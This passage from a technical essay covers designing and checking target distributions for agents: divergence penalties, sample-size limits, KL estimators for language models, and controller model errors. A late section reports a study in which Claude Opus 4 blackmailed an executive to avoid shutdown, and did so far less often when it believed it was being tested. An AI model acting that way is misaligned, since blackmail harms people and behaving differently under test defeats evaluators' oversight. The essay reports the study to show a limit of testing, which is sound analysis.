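In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from including states in the penalty, and changing the divergence added little. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.2, better than any chi-squared penalty. For a language model, where penalties on actions and on states are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.9 and KL 16.8, a difference within the variation between seeds. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared worked well over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a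 designer who has to choose a weight without the true reward.

The method estimates the divergence by training a network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's. A network trained on a million recorded states would learn very little about an outcome with a probability of one in a billion, so the figures for rare disasters in the earlier table are not achievable in practice.

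A chi-squared penalty can also be too restrictive. When a program chooses among a language model's drafts, the penalty makes each draft's weight rise only linearly with its reward, instead of exponentially as under KL. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared these rules with up to 1,024 drafts per question. With many drafts, the exponential rule often chose answers with higher rewards but lower quality. The linear rule avoided this but soon stopped improving. Measuring the tail of the rewards for each question and using it to choose an intermediate rule worked better. The tails varied widely over 500 prompts. A "heavy" tail in this paper means that many drafts score close to the maximum, not that there are rare, enormous errors, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

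### Aiming at a set value

Aspiration-based agents need no base distribution. The designer sets an aspiration, and the agent makes its expected total equal to that value instead of as large as possible. For example, when the room with underfloor heating is cold, the low setting makes it comfortable the next day with probability 0.50 and the high setting with probability 0.85. An agent with an aspiration of 0.75 chooses the high setting on 71% of such evenings. When the task spans many days, the agent works out the highest and lowest totals it could expect from each state, randomizes between an action that would fall short of the aspiration and one that would exceed it, and adjusts the aspiration for the next day. If its model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies between the highest and lowest possible totals, its expected total equals the aspiration exactly.

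Usually, many policies have the same expected total, and some are terrible. A controller with an aspiration of an average of 20 °C could keep the house at 5 °C on half of days and 35 °C on the other half. The designer therefore must add rules for choosing among the policies, such as preferring those that change the surroundings least, and most of the safety comes from these rules. A target distribution would exclude the 5 °C and 35 °C days directly, because it specifies more than an average.

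An agent with an aspiration has no reason to maximize its score, but the score can still be wrong. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an agent that aspires to an expected reward 15 above the starting policy's could reach it through a one-in-100,000 chance of an error above a million.

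## Checking the target and checking the agent

A wrong target does less harm if someone finds the mistake before the agent acts on it. A house can end up cold because the target doesn't express what the household wanted, or because the controller doesn't match the target. These failures need different checks, because a low divergence from the target doesn't show that the target was right.

### Reading samples from the target

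To find out which outcomes score highest under a reward function, a designer has to maximise it, which usually means building the agent first. With a target distribution, the designer can sample outcomes and show them to people before building an agent.

Suppose a programmer turns the household's shares of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) into a target for whole winters by drawing each of 180 days independently. The sampled winters have 18 uncomfortable days on average, usually between 10 and 26, and about one winter in three has two cold days in a row. The household never mentioned consecutive days, so the programmer's assumption of independence determined how often cold days follow each other. Seeing the samples gives the household a chance to object.

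This works only if the designer can sample from the target. For a Boltzmann target, the usual method is to draw outcomes from the reference distribution and reweight them by exp(r/β), but reweighting can't add an outcome that was never drawn. In the earlier example of the faulty thermometer, the fault occurs on 84% of days under the target but has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution. A reviewer who reweights 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of never seeing the fault, in which case the sample looks like the household's own target. To find such an error, the designer has to search for outcomes with unusually high rewards, as Kwa and colleagues did with language reward models.

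### Shares that hide combinations

A person reading samples can judge whether a single outcome is acceptable and estimate how often one feature appears, but judging how often features occur together is much harder. Suppose the owners of the two flats want each flat to be warm on half of the coldest nights. The table gives three targets that satisfy this.

| Target | Both warm | Only upstairs warm | Only downstairs warm | Neither warm |
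|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Perfectly opposed | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A tenant who logs only her own flat gets the same record in each case. For the boiler that can heat only one flat at a time, the owners intended the target in the last row. Under the correlated target, everyone in the building is cold on the same nights.

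A reviewer who looks at both flats together will soon notice the difference, but checking pairs isn't always enough. Suppose the flats are independent and an alarm is on exactly when one flat is warm and the other cold. Any two of these three features look independent, although the two flats together determine the alarm. A target over 20 yes-or-no features has 20 individual shares, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so nobody can read through and check them all.

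### Outcomes too rare to appear

Suppose someone types 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁹ for the daily probability of a house fire. A household that reads 100 sampled days has a 90% chance of seeing no fire, so it probably won't catch the mistake.

The designer can instead look up the target's probability for a fire. If the target is known only up to a constant, the ratio of a fire's probability to a cold day's is enough, because the constant cancels. This check catches only the outcomes that somebody thinks to name. To find others, the designer can sample from the target with all ordinary days excluded, if that is feasible, and read the samples.

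There is usually no formula for the probability that an agent does something bad, so an inspector has to estimate it by running trials and counting bad events. If a bad event has probability q in each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)ᴺ. With q at one in 1,000 and N at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a bad event show, at 95% confidence, only that q is below about one in 1,000. In general, N such trials put an upper limit of about 3/N on q at the same confidence.

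To show that the daily probability of a fire is below one in a billion, an inspector would need about three billion days without a fire, equivalent to monitoring a million houses for nearly 17 winters. This assumes that the days are independent and resemble future ones. If every controller has the same software error and it first takes effect on a certain date, a million houses can record no fires until that date and then fail together.

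### What samples can prove about the divergence

Estimating the whole divergence at once, instead of counting rare events, is also limited by the number of samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) covers the case where one distribution is known completely and only N samples are available from the other. It considers lower bounds on the KL divergence, averaged over the known distribution, that are correct with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the two distributions are. It proves that any such bound is below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. A designer usually knows the target and samples the agent, so the theorem limits the lower bound the designer can prove on the forward KL, D(τ‖p). With 3,000 days as samples, the limit is 8.0 nats.

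The proof compares any agent with a second one that behaves the same way except that each day, with probability 1/N, it draws its outcome from the target. The second agent gives every outcome at least 1/N of its target probability, so its forward KL is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of its N-day logs contain no draws from the target, and those logs have the same distribution as the first agent's. A method that often gave the first agent a lower bound above ln N would therefore give the second agent a false bound too often.

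The always-comfortable controller has an infinite forward KL from the household's target. After 3,000 comfortable days, an inspector can't rule out a controller that produces one cold and one hot day in every 2,000, and that controller's forward KL is only 0.37 nats. So the inspector can't conclude from the log that the divergence is more than 0.37 nats, even though it is infinite.

The reverse KL doesn't have this limit if the target is a known formula. Suppose the target gives a blocked flue a probability of one in a trillion, and the controller blocks it every day. A month of logs is enough to prove a reverse KL of more than 20 nats, although ln 30 is only 3.4. The limit does apply if the target is known only through examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the theorem for n samples from each distribution, and in that form it covers both the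 forward and the reverse KL. Proving a divergence of 20 nats would then take about 500 million samples from each.

These are lower bounds, which can show that an agent is far from its target. To show that it is close, a designer needs an upper bound, and Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, show that samples alone can't provide one. For any estimator and any number of samples, they construct two distributions whose estimated divergence is almost always low, although their true divergence is arbitrarily higher. The two distributions are nearly identical except in a region so improbable that the samples almost never reach it.

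If the heater's target gives fires a probability of zero but its controller causes one on one day in 100,000, the reverse KL is infinite. Yet 97% of 3,000-day logs would contain no fire. Pichler and colleagues note that an upper bound requires assumptions about the distributions that the samples can't confirm.

A designer who wrote the target has some of the missing information. Suppose the target gives fires a probability of one in a billion. After 3,000 days without a fire, the designer can be 95% confident that the daily probability of fire is at most 0.001, so fires add at most 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁹), or 0.014 nats, to the reverse KL. This bound is valid, but it is small mainly because the reverse KL penalises rare disasters so lightly, and the controller could still burn the house down once every thousand days without exceeding it.

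*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) studies how many samples a test needs to distinguish an agent that matches a known target from one that is far from it. If "far" means a KL divergence above some threshold, no number of samples is enough in general. If distance is measured by total variation, the test needs about √n/ε² samples for a target over n outcomes, where ε is the distance to detect. For ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100,000 samples when the outcomes are described by 20 yes-or-no features and 100 million when there are 40.

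Real agents never match the target exactly. A test that must also pass agents within a small total variation of the target needs many more samples, about 40 billion for 40 features. If it must instead pass agents within a small chi-squared divergence, it needs close to √n samples. All of these tests would miss the fires, because one fire in a thousand days changes the total variation by only 0.001.

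### Estimating KL for a language model

For a language model, developers can average the log-ratio of each sampled text's probability to its probability under a reference. Three estimators are common, usually called k1, k2 and k3, which John Schulman described in 2020. For a sample x from the policy,

$$k_1=\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)},\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\Big(\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\tau(x)}{p(x)}-1+\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)},$$

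where τ is a target whose probabilities are known or, in most language model training, the reference policy.

Policy B's true divergence from the household's target is 0.051 nats. The estimator k2 is biased and averages 0.029 nats. The other two estimators are correct on average, but their values for a 30-day month vary widely.

| Uncomfortable days in the month | Probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
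| 0 | 55% | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.028 | 0.163 |

The true divergence is never negative, and neither is the k3 estimate, but the k1 estimate can be. Developers often prefer k3 partly for its lower variance, but here its variance is about twice that of k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that k3 is not guaranteed to improve on k1 and that its variance can be unbounded.

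The k3 estimator can also be badly wrong when an agent never produces an outcome that has positive probability under the target. For the controller that always keeps the room comfortable, k1 gives the correct 0.105 nats every day, but k3 gives 0.005, about a twentieth of the true value. More data doesn't fix the error, because the correction term τ/p − 1 averages zero only if the agent produces each of the target's possible outcomes at least some of the time.

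Amini and colleagues recommend a different estimator. It calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the token the model picked, and adds these values up along the sampled text. This estimator is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than k1. In their test, which compared GPT-2 before and after training to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates. It works because both models' token probabilities are known, so it doesn't help with outcomes such as room temperature, whose probabilities depend on the weather.

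An accurate estimate can still train a model towards the wrong objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines where developers put the estimate. If they subtract it from the reward, training makes texts with high estimates less likely. If they add it to the loss, training differentiates the estimate while treating the sampled text as fixed.

| Estimator | Place | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
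|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reduces reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong direction of update | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Reduces forward KL at each token | Stable |

The second row adds noise but has no effect on average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so the changes in log-probability cancel when averaged over the model's own texts. The last row is the standard choice in GRPO, so developers who use it and report a reverse-KL penalty are applying a different penalty.

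Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and compared the two stable choices. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training, with k1 in the reward than with the other choice. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. These scores measure accuracy rather than closeness to a target, but the analysis is relevant to checking an agent because a developer's dashboard can show a correct KL estimate throughout training while the penalty has a different effect on training.

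*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes another problem with penalizing each token separately. An opening word such as "Ahoy" may add little to the divergence but lead the model into a paragraph of pirate talk that the reference model would hardly ever write. A per-token penalty in the loss doesn't count that later divergence against the first word. To fix this, the paper adds the log-ratios of all later tokens to each token's training signal.

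### When the controller's model is wrong

A controller can also miss its target because its model of the system is wrong. Guillen Pegueroles and Russo (2019), in *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control*, analyse this for systems of the form

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t+\text{noise},$$

where the noise and the target are both bell curves, the target centres states and actions on zero, and the controller plans over an infinite horizon. The controller uses estimates of A and B that may be wrong. They show how to compute two regions numerically. If the estimates lie in the first, the system is stable. If they lie in the second, then at every step the state has a probability below δ of being more than M times as far from zero as it was at the start.

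In the paper's example, the state is a single number, A is 1.27 and B is 0.04, so any deviation grows by 27% a step without control. The noise has a variance of 0.6, and the target state variance is 0.2. No controller could make the state follow this target, because the noise alone has three times the target variance, yet the paper claims that the optimal policy does. According to the paper's equations, the state variance settles at about 1.55.

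Suppose the controller's model has the correct value for A but the wrong value for B. If the model sets B to 0.02, half its true value, it underestimates the effect of each action, so the controller acts about twice as strongly as it should, but the system stays stable. If the model sets B to 0.08, the actions are too weak and deviations grow by 2% a step. The system is stable when the assumed value of B is between about 0.0085 and 0.073.

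Neither region limits the KL divergence from the target, and the analysis doesn't cover errors in the target. The safety condition applies to each step separately, so with the example's δ of 0.1 and M of 3, the state could exceed the limit on nearly 18 of 180 days, and a long run would probably exceed it at some point. Guillen Pegueroles and Russo omit or defer several proofs, including those for a controller that improves its model as it runs.

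### Measuring a latent variable

If the target covers a latent variable such as comfort, the inspector also needs a model to infer that variable from observations. Sensor tampering or a change in what the variable represents can make the inference wrong. Ordinary modeling errors can too, especially if the inspector uses the agent's own model.

Suppose a controller aims to keep a room comfortable on 90% of days and chooses among 100 heating schedules, each of which would actually keep it comfortable on 75% of days. Its model's estimates of these percentages have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. There is a 97% chance that the model rates at least one schedule between 88% and 92%, in which case the controller picks that one. The controller calculates a divergence from the target close to 0, but the household gets about 45 uncomfortable days in a 180-day season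 instead of 18.

A second model with independent errors would probably reveal the problem, because the controller didn't choose the schedule based on that model's mistakes. This advantage disappears if anyone trains the controller against the second model. The inspector also has to measure the second model's error rate, which requires days that people have labelled by hand. If the model mislabels 10 of 100 such days, its true error rate could be from 5% to 18%, a range wider than the difference between policies A and B.

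### Agents that behave differently when tested

All of these statistics assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If an agent recognises a test, its outcomes may follow a different distribution there than in use, and running more tests then only gives a more precise estimate of the test distribution.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues measured such a difference in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They put Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they asked the model to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

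The experiment didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap, and a model's statement may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But if the same rates held for an agent that always knew whether it was being tested, an inspector who ran 3,000 tests would estimate its blackmail rate at between 5.6% and 7.4%, about an eighth of the true rate.

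Monitoring the agent in real use avoids this problem for common behaviour, but it is not an acceptable way to discover that the agent can cause a disaster. Before deployment, a developer can train a program to distinguish test inputs from real ones. If the program succeeds, the agent may be able to distinguish them too, but even if it fails, the agent might detect a difference that the program missed.

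### An order for the checks

The checks on the target come first, because there is little point in measuring how well an agent matches a target that nobody wants.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read samples from the target | Common outcomes that nobody wants | Rare outcomes, and most combinations of features |
| 2. Look up the probabilities of named outcomes and combinations | Mistakes about rare events, and features that wrongly go together | Outcomes that nobody thought to name |
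| 3. Search for outcomes with extreme rewards, if the target comes from a reward | Errors that dominate the target but never appear in samples | Errors the search doesn't reach |
| 4. Compute the nearest distribution the agent can reach | Unwanted trade-offs when the target is out of reach | Trade-offs that the model of the system gets wrong |
| 5. Vary the controller's model | How large an error in the model it can tolerate | Kinds of error that nobody tried |
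| 6. Check the estimator and where the training code uses it | A penalty that trains towards a different objective | Whether the trained agent matches the target |
| 7. Compare a log of outcomes with the target | Frequent departures from the target | Events rarer than about 3/N |
| 8. Repeat the measurement with instruments the agent neither uses nor controls | Tampering, and errors in the agent's own model | Errors that both measurements share |
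| 9. Compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use | Common behaviour that changes under test | Behaviour in situations that haven't yet arisen |
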